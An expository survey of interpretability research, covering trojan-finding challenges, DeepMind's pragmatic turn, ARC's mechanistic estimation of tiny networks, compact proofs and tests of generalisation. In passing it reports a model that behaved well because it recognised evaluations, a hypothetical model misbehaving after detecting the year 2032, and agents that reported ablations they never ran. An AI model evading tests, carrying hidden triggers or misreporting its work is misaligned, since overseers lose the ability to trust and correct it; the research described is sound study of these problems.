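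Two networks are weak evidence for either conclusion. The classifier's solution hardly counts as a program in a strict sense. A neuron that computes a weighted sum of pixels already compares an image with a template, and Casper happened to choose a rule of that form. The transformer's rule was full of arbitrary constants. It takes a few lines of Python but, unlike modular addition, has no obvious short form in attention and neurons. The outcomes may therefore reflect how well each rule suited its network more than whether networks generally tend to learn programs. A single training run also can't show that other runs would fail to find the rule.

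The boundary between interpolation and a program isn't very sharp either. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered an algorithm of a sort, a lookup followed by two comparisons, though it isn't Casper's algorithm. Its four lists of 113 numbers are much shorter than a table of 12,769 answers, and a person could apply them with pencil and paper.

They didn't consider this a failure of interpretability, because they wanted to know what the network does and didn't expect the secret rule to improve predictions of its behaviour. They are right about faithfulness, since the network disagrees with the rule on about 1.4% of all pairs. Someone who had guessed the rule and offered it as the explanation would have been wrong about the network's mechanism and some of its answers. Casper's worry applies more strongly to "microscope AI", the hope that people can learn new facts about the world by inspecting a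 model trained on it, because a researcher could understand such a network very well and still not learn the law behind its data. Casper also noted that the solution did not explain why the network's mistakes cluster at the curved edges when it had learned the stripes so well.

For his next competition, Casper switched to networks that classify photographs and contain trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. In his earlier tests, people using the best existing method picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Competitors have to find a fault that an engineer would want to know about, even if no one can write down the network's algorithm.

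### Judging work by what it lets people do

Nanda, who had co-funded the prizes for Casper's challenges, moved towards a similar view. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024 and does less basic science. In early 2025 he told applicants in *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* that most interpretability work studies "arbitrary, often toy, problems". He preferred projects that try to beat ordinary methods at a task that can be defined without mentioning interpretability. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda now thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

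In its December 2025 statement, Google DeepMind's team, which Nanda leads, thanks Casper among the people who had made its points earlier. The statement's main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They did this with very little understanding of what was happening inside the model. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said in cruder words that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here.

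The team had learned a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It spent months improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations without finding out whether they were useful. It learned much more by trying them on what it calls proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal on future ones. One such task is to uncover a model organism's hidden goal.

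Networks for known tasks do badly by this standard. The team recommends open-ended exploration only in settings that resemble important aspects of future systems, and excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and purpose-built model organisms. It thinks a researcher can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It says projects on such networks can still be great, but need a more convincing goal and test. The modulo 113 work would partly meet this standard because its ablations confirmed definite predictions, but it had no comparable test of whether the understanding helped with anything outside the network.

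Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn the same demand into a general criterion. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions towards some goal outside interpretability. They grade it on concreteness (how exactly it specifies the action) and validation (how well the evidence shows that the action helps). A method for editing a model, tested against prompting and fine-tuning, scores high on both, while a paper whose findings "could inform safety research" scores low. They place early circuit analyses of language models at the low end, though they consider such exploratory work necessary. The modulo 113 result presumably belongs at the low end too.

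They are less critical of simplified tasks than Casper is. They value these tasks as controlled testbeds but warn that insights from them may not carry over to realistic settings. They list successful transfer from toy settings to frontier models as one sign that a method has captured something robust. A researcher can meet that criterion by developing a method on toy tasks and then showing that it works on frontier models.

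Some supporters of interpretability share this impatience. Potts, who defends the field against several kinds of sceptic, urges researchers to stop working only on toy problems that demonstrate a method and hoping that someone else will apply it to something important. He also concedes that he has no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, the company fixed it without mechanistic analysis. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, likewise finds that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action".

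### Failing to transfer and transferring too slowly

These critics make two claims that need different evidence. One is that findings do not transfer, meaning that other networks lack the mechanism, the method gives wrong answers on them, or the theory makes wrong predictions about them. This is a claim about networks, and experiments can refute it. Casper's remarks on interpolation and the warning about weird quirks are both claims of this kind.

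A finding can also transfer too slowly to matter. Perhaps researchers could work up from modular addition to language models in thirty years, but need answers about dangerous systems in five. Discovering Fourier features in a language model would not answer this objection, which is about how much work the research takes and how much time is available. On AXRP, Casper gave it as a reason to do more engineering work if highly capable systems might arrive soon. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five. The team admits that anyone confident of much longer timelines will feel less urgency, but argues that frequent feedback speeds up research on any timescale.

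The team relies mainly on the argument from time and cost. It does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with enough investment, and calls it one bet among several. (A rival programme draws the opposite lesson and wants complete explanations of small networks first.)

A commenter on Google DeepMind's statement replied that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had them, and that a ten-year limit would only have distracted them. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest insights and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it argues that researchers already prefer such work, so an additional researcher will probably do more good elsewhere. That is a judgement about how the field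 divides its effort, and the team admits that it is hard to tell how many people are really attempting ambitious reverse-engineering.

The argument from effort also depends on how much human labour an explanation takes, and this has changed since 2023. According to the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, AI models already carry out interpretability research when instructed, and in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. Some agents reported ablation studies that their code showed they had never run. Casper had called for automated hypothesis generation, and agents now do something close to it, but someone still has to check which hypotheses are true. Networks with a known mechanism may be more useful for checking these agents' explanations than they were for practising interpretability by hand.

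## The view that small networks must be fully explained first

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, drew a different lesson from the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) presents a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Most of these networks have no full explanation yet. ARC thinks that interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that explaining a network with a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain a language model with billions. It hopes the collection will either help the field reach that point or show how hard the problem is.

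The collection also partly answers Casper's complaint about convenient tasks, because ARC published, alongside the successes, a network that it had worked on at length and failed to explain.

### An explanation as an estimate

ARC suspects that the neglect comes partly from confusion about what an explanation is. It proposes that explaining a trained network means estimating, from its weights, how well it performs. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Performance strictly means the loss, but ARC's examples use accuracy. The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. Sampling works on any network but doesn't show why the network succeeds.

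Mechanistic estimates can be very crude. If a network has to choose among ten positions, someone can deduce an accuracy of 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore compares an estimate's error with the error that sampling would achieve using the same amount of computing. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, the typical sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 random inputs and 0.07 points with 100,000. Although sampling improves slowly, it is hard to beat, and ARC would call matching it on most of the larger networks in the collection a "major research breakthrough".

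ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduces the conjecture behind this goal, the matching sampling principle. According to the conjecture, some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice, such as a record of how training shaped the weights. If the conjecture is true, a researcher could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

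ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, is counted in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. An explanation's total is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation, plus the surprise that remains once one accepts it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases.

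- With no explanation, this is like calling 256 coin tosses correctly, for a total of 256 bits.
- The final gate is an OR gate, whose output is TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and reduces the surprise of each case to 0.415 bits, for a total of about 107.
- The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. It takes 23 bits to check this gate by gate, and then no surprise remains, because a statement or its opposite is always true.

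ARC says that someone fully understands a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. By this measure, a lookup table can be a good explanation if the network has only memorised facts and no shorter explanation exists.

The number of bits depends on what else the circuit could have been. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit if AND was the only alternative, but as 2 bits if four kinds of gate were equally likely. A trained network has no predefined list of alternatives, and the amount of optimisation behind it is hard to measure, so the definition is less exact than it looks. ARC now concentrates on matching sampling, which it considers easier than full understanding.

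### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that read a list of random numbers and give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which take in one number at a time and update a small memory. If h is the memory (one value per neuron) and x is the next number, the update is

new h = ReLU(W·h + v·x)

where W and v are weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position.

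The smallest network that ARC works through has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers and has to pick the second-largest, which is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After both numbers, the first neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other neuron holds the amount by which it falls short, so one of them is always zero. On the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The network then scores the first position 2 and the second −2, so it correctly picks the 3.

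The trained network is close to this design. Because ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input space. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the answer is always right only if the coefficients are equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only in two thin slivers where the inputs are almost the same. The slivers cover 1/(2π × 2,048) of all cases, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. This calculation took a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

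The surprise is about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and the size of four of them (14 bits), compared the coefficients in four regions (4 bits), and found them nearly equal in the other two (22 bits). ARC thinks it plausible that training had to supply about that much optimisation, and considers the network fully understood.

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC no longer accepts a region-by-region check as an explanation. Instead, ARC used approximate symmetries to deal with many regions at once. The resulting estimates roughly matched sampling, and ARC thinks it has "more-or-less" a full understanding of the network. It also used the analysis to build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

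The third network has sixteen neurons and 432 weights, and it is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive almost no input from the rest of the memory, and could interpret five neurons this way. The table gives the approximate meaning of each, with its values for a list that begins 0.5, 2, 1.

| Neuron | What it holds after each number | After 0.5, 2, 1 |
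|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 2 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that record | 0 |
| 7 | How far the latest number falls short of the record | 1 |
| 6 | The same shortfall, ignoring the next-to-last number | 0 |
| 1 | The same shortfall, ignoring the third-to-last number | 1 |

(If all the numbers so far are negative, the record is zero.)

At each step, the weights make neuron 2 add its previous value (the old record) to that of neuron 4 (the excess), which gives the new record. Neuron 4 subtracts the same sum from the incoming number, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

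Neurons 6 and 1 are useful because leaving one number out of a list changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. That design needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be a copy of it.

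At this point ARC got stuck. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its own design. The five readings are also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. Estimating the accuracy requires knowing how often the network fails, but the readings describe what its neurons do when the approximations hold. Someone who knew all five readings would understand why the network might do well, but would have no grounds for predicting 95% accuracy rather than 85% or 99%.

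### Attempts on the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights, and to do so as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because one estimate could be close by luck, the method must also work on average over copies of the network with noise added to the weights or, preferably, over networks trained from other random starting points.

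At least two readers made progress on the mechanism. One closely modelled four of the neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest arrived, but said this was far from a complete explanation. Martin Keane sorted most of the neurons into what he called comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons. He agreed with ARC that neuron 7 compares the latest number with the largest so far. He also found that the network was always right when he set every number except the largest two to zero, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight. Almost any ablation badly damaged the network's accuracy, which suggests that few neurons are dispensable.

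Neither reader posted an estimate that met the challenge. Keane had an approximate account of how the memory encodes positions, but parts of it relied on patterns he had observed while running the network. ARC's standard requires deducing those patterns from the weights.

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights over random inputs, without running the network. Their method starts from the bell-curve distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to work out how each layer changes it. It tracks averages, variances and correlations, then progressively finer departures from a bell curve.

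They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor of the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

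Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after every step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. Trained networks have learned structure that random ones lack. A few unusual patterns among their activations can matter a great deal, and the method would need a specification of which ones to follow.

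Even random networks are difficult when they are deep. In June 2026 ARC announced a contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The first phase used networks with 32 layers. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reduced the error to about a quarter of that of ordinary sampling, but it did so by running every network on the same well-chosen set of inputs. A participant's account of the contest, jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, describes sampling as "the actual frontier" of that phase. These results show how far practice is from the matching sampling principle, but they don't refute it, because the principle concerns what is possible with suitable advice.

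### Proofs built from an explanation

A stricter approach is to prove that a network performs well. Running a small network on every input can prove this, but the proof is long and gives no insight. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to find shorter proofs by using an understanding of the network's mechanism.

The 151 networks studied are one-layer transformers with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head copies the numbers it attends to, and it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so a single 63 narrowly outweighs three 62s.

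Each proof is a calculation on the weights that gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of doing the calculation and measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
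| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder accounting for errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the network's architecture to show that if the network is right on certain simplified lists, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, then it must also be right on every list made up of those values. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof does not need to check all the simplified lists. It relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and assumes the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out.

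The short proofs are weak because they rely on worst-case reasoning. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But someone who bounds the two parts separately has to allow for a total as low as −10, because each part gets its own worst value of y. The third proof in the table avoids some of these mismatches by grouping terms that share a variable. Without this grouping, the guarantee falls by half.

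Not every mismatch can be avoided in this way. Gross and colleagues replaced several matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error. The errors largely did not accumulate, but they could find no short argument for why, so their proof had to assume the worst combination. The resulting error bound was several orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect the same problem in larger networks, where errors pass through more layers.

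The proofs nonetheless provide a test of faithfulness. Among short proofs that assume attention depends only on the size of the number, the guarantee was generally stronger for networks where this assumption was closer to true. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof lowers the guarantee to allow for everything the explanation gets wrong.

Yip and colleagues applied this approach to their integral reading of modular addition. For each frequency k, the integral is

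∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full circle and k includes the factor 2π/59. Each neuron supplies the value at one angle φ, and the output weights add the values up. The right-hand side is the cosine that the network needs to score candidate c. With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons the sum would be exact.

Yip and colleagues ran every input and found an actual error of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Using the weights alone, they could guarantee only that the error was below 48% to 70%. This bound is informative, since one of 100% or more would have been useless, but it is 11 to 16 times the true error. It does not account for the way too many neurons in one part of the circle can partly make up for too few in the next. They also trained networks from 151 random starting points. In 100 of these networks, every neuron had the same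 main frequency at its input and output, as the interpretation requires, and most of those 100 fitted the rest of the interpretation well.

ARC funded the work of Gross and colleagues but doesn't think that proofs will work for large networks. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between the parts, including those that nobody has reason to expect. Similarly, nobody has proved that one in ten digits of π is a zero, though there is no reason to expect anything else. ARC would accept that kind of reasoning about networks, as long as the conclusion can be revised when someone points out more structure. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this on the network that finds the largest number. He roughly followed the outline of the second proof in the table but approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst. According to ARC, his estimates came much closer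 to the true accuracy than the guarantees did. However, an estimate can be wrong without anyone knowing it.

### Whether an explanation has to be complete

The pragmatic reply is that useful explanations are rarely complete. For example, Anthropic's researchers would get no credit under ARC's standard for their intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

ARC's best answer concerns rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, and an explanation that covered 99.9% of the model's behaviour might leave out this failure. Estimates from the weights could help because they don't depend on observing the event. Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks, using as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, and estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical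 error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would usually have found no cases. The random networks contained no deliberately hidden behaviour, so this is evidence about rare events in general and not yet about deception.

Yip and colleagues give a less dramatic example of what an incomplete explanation can miss. In their networks, the cosine for each main frequency is multiplied by |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs. The main frequencies alone should therefore produce a weak signal on those pairs. But a formula with this factor explained only 86% of the variation in the scores, compared with 98% without it. The difference came from a much weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which a researcher could easily have dismissed as noise. This wave supports the right answer just where the main signal fades.

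Both examples show that it is risky not to know how much the unexplained part matters, but not that people need to understand everything. ARC seems to accept a similar view, since it says even partial success at estimating rare events could be useful in practice.

It is also doubtful that ARC's standard measures understanding. A program could produce an excellent estimate by tracking millions of correlations that no person could follow, and a person can learn a good deal from the five readable neurons without being able to estimate anything. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but grants that it may not be "interpretability". Researchers who want people to understand networks have reason to value the partial reading more than ARC does.

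ARC also argues that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so explaining the small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model. Explaining them is a reasonable test of current methods, but the argument is weaker as a claim about the networks themselves, because a language model might use a different mechanism for the same tasks. The trained network also has only 16 neurons for a task that takes 22 in ARC's tidy design. It may be hard to interpret partly because it is so small, in which case a wider network trained on the same task might be easier.

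### Tasks that count as solved

ARC mentions earlier work on brackets, modular addition and groups as attempts at full understanding, but thinks the field is still far from understanding its own small networks in the sense ARC means. By that standard, even the network for addition modulo 113 is not fully explained, because Nanda and colleagues did not derive its accuracy from its weights.

Predicting 100% accuracy would not be enough either, because sampling a single input gives the correct figure for a network that is always right. A fair test would be to add noise to the weights until the network made mistakes, then work out from the weights how many of the 12,769 answers were wrong. The ideal circle algorithm does not help by itself, because it is always right and so predicts perfect accuracy however much noise is added. A method would have to show how noise in the five frequencies, and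 in the 79 neurons that do not fit the simple formula, affects the scores. The bound from Yip and colleagues is a step towards this, but it covers only one layer of a related network.

For modular addition, "solved" therefore means that researchers know the algorithm and have shown that the network depends on it. An automated method that misses the five frequencies is at fault, but nobody can be sure that a method is wrong if it reports further structure. Researchers who need a complete account to check methods against have to build the network themselves. Researchers can also use proofs to compare competing explanations, as they have done for networks that perform group multiplication.

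## How to test whether a finding carries over

To test whether a result on a small network generalises, a researcher must first specify what should carry over and to which networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a problem of samples and populations. A researcher examines one network with one architecture, one set of starting weights and one training set, but usually wants to learn about other networks. The field has no agreed way to decide which other networks the result applies to.

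Someone who only wants to understand one widely used model can ignore whether findings carry over to other models. Automated tools might also make it practical to analyse every new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the analyses. The tools would also have to work on each new model, so researchers would still need to test whether methods carry over, even if they didn't rely on mechanisms doing so.

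### What the original evidence supports

A finding cannot carry over in a stronger form than the original experiment supported. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder for causal questions. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

- **Association.** If the activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can decode refusal from that layer. The layer may still play no part in producing it.
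- **Intervention.** If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they influence refusal on the prompts tested. Other parts of the model may do so too, and the effect may disappear on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's training).
- **Counterfactual.** For one prompt that drew a harmful answer, a researcher can ask what change in the activations would have produced a refusal. The answer applies only to that prompt unless the researcher also knows how the parts of the model interact.

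Joshi and colleagues think researchers can rarely verify counterfactual claims. That seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, because anyone with the weights can rerun the prompt with altered activations. The harder parts are deciding what else to hold fixed and ruling out other pathways that would have had the same effect.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. A reader could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method had shown, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They call these potential gaps, since such verbs may only be a convention. They also apply their argument to the pragmatic approach of Google DeepMind's team. They argue that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy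 but fail at the goal.

Even a successful intervention on a component doesn't settle what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops a bird's song, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region eventually sings again. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so it doesn't isolate what the silenced region does. Neural networks pose a related difficulty because later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head.

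Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. Researchers can work out how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same across seeds, tasks and model sizes, only after they have done this. The modulo 113 work largely met this standard for one network, since its ablations removed specific frequencies with specific predicted effects.

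### New inputs to the same network

An explanation should also hold for inputs that researchers did not use to find it. This requirement is easy to overlook with addition modulo 113, because researchers can check all 12,769 input pairs. They cannot check every string of brackets, because there is always a longer or more deeply nested one.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. They then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the opening bracket that the next closing bracket must match. An attention head does this by comparing a list of numbers from the current position (the query) with a similar list from each earlier position (its key). The researchers collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and kept only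 the few directions along which these varied most, a common way to make a head easier to interpret.

On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, a simplified version of the network with only four directions reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original could often handle. It kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed on harder strings.

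A different simplification erred in the other direction and made the network look more accurate than it was. It restricted the head to attending only to its highest-scoring position, and it matched the original on everything except deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained on Java code. It appeared when they tested the networks on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was clearest for a head that behaved like an induction head. When the networks had to repeat an earlier name, simplifying this head left 75% of the correct predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on an unfamiliar language. A close fit on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will hold on unfamiliar data.

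In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had more success with forecasts. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of round brackets was valid. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required proper nesting. The string ))(( satisfies only the first rule, because it has two brackets of each kind but they are not properly nested. All the networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On strings like ))((, some followed the counting rule, some leaned towards the nesting rule, and 18 relied only on the first symbol.

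The researchers looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. But about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

For randomly held-out networks, the training settings predicted the outcome better than the heads did. Given one network that followed the nesting rule and one that didn't, a predictor that knew only the depth, width and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) ranked them correctly 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the heads. But for combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictor had never seen, it ranked only 54% of such pairs correctly, close to guessing, compared with 73% for the heads.

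Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. A network can move either the first auxiliary verb ("doesn't") or the main one ("does") to the front of "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that the network would move the main auxiliary, with a score of 76% on the same measure.

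These heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues made the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions, the nesting rule grew weaker in networks with one kind of head and stronger in networks with another, although both kinds were more common in networks that followed the rule. This contrast depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When heads were classified on familiar strings, as in the forecast, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. In the question networks, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing. A head can therefore reliably predict that a network follows a rule without implementing the rule itself, so its presence can support a forecast but is not enough to show that two networks share a mechanism.

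### When two networks share a mechanism

Two networks can resemble each other in one respect and differ in another, so "the same mechanism" needs a definition. Trott distinguishes five senses:

- **Functional:** components in both networks do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Developmental:** the components appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
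- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, for example, works together with a head that looks one token back.
- **Configurational:** they occupy corresponding regions or form corresponding shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards the functional sense as the minimum and the others as additional evidence. To try out the framework, he studied attention heads that look one token back in Pythia, a family of language models released for research. He used nine random seeds for each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined every network at 16 points in training. The networks read ten English stories, and he scored each head by

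R = (1/(n−1)) Σ A(i, i−1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i−1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always looked one token back would score 1.

In all four model sizes, the strongest such head emerged around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all 36 networks. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores.

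The heads' position was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across sizes there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Within this family, a claim about when the heads form would therefore carry over better than a claim about where they form. But all 36 networks learned from the same data, so the timing may differ in other families. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the output, so he didn't show that the finding carries over in the functional sense, which he considers the minimum.

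### Five designs

Researchers can test a transfer claim in five main ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | If the finding holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | It was not an accident of one set of starting weights | It may describe only one of several solutions |
| New architectures | It does not depend on one network design | The design may be part of the cause |
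| New tasks | It extends at least to these tasks | It may depend on something peculiar to the first task |
| Natural models | It extends to networks trained for other purposes | The models may lack it, or the method may have missed it |
| Predictions fixed before looking | The researchers understood it well enough to forecast the result | Their account was wrong or incomplete |

Researchers can fix predictions in advance for any of the other tests, and do best to combine the two.

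Retraining with new seeds is the test that takes the least compute for a small network, but researchers often skip it for language models. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that most circuit analyses cover a single model, often at a single point in training. This is risky because another training run can produce a network that behaves differently. In Li and colleagues' networks, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data could shift a network's score on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points while barely changing its score on familiar ones.

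A difference between seeds can also come from the method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one automated method can find substantially different circuits when researchers rerun it on the same data. Repeated runs of a procedure designed to be stable produced circuits in image classifiers that overlapped by 97% on average. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis on one network before concluding that two networks differ.

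A finding that doesn't carry over across random seeds can still support a theory. The networks for addition modulo 113 used different frequencies in different runs, which refutes any claim that particular frequencies carry over. But He and colleagues argue that the random starting weights decide which frequencies a network uses, and if they are right, the frequencies should differ between runs.

Whether a finding carries over to a new architecture depends on how different that architecture is. None of the one-layer transformers that Li and colleagues trained learned the nesting rule, though many of the deeper ones did. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. The unfamiliar strings were scored so that 100% means consistently rejecting badly nested strings. Every LSTM scored above 60%, while 66 of the 270 transformers scored zero. The claim that one-layer transformers prefer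 counting to nesting would therefore have held up, but it would have been wrong to extend it to "networks" in general.

### New tasks and the sampling problem

Testing more tasks helps only if researchers can say what the tasks represent. Suppose researchers list every rule up to a certain length in a small programming language, draw 20 at random, train a network on each and explain all 20 networks. They can then conclude with 95% confidence that they would fail on fewer than about 14% of the rules on the list. Twenty tasks chosen because they looked tractable would not support that conclusion, however good the explanations were. This is a statistical version of Casper's complaint about task choice.

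Even the random sample would support conclusions only about the list it was drawn from, which may have little in common with what language models do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials with human participants, recommends that every study state which population, tasks and settings its findings should cover, and what further evidence would be needed to apply them more widely. Interpretability researchers could do the same. Convenient tasks remain useful for refuting universal claims, because one clear counterexample from any task is enough.

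What counts as one task is also unclear. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in surface features, such as the number of people in a sentence. In 86 of 136 pairs, the circuit for one variant also explained the model's behaviour on the other, but not the reverse. In these cases, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may only overlap. A researcher who tested only one direction might have reported success or failure, depending on which direction they chose.

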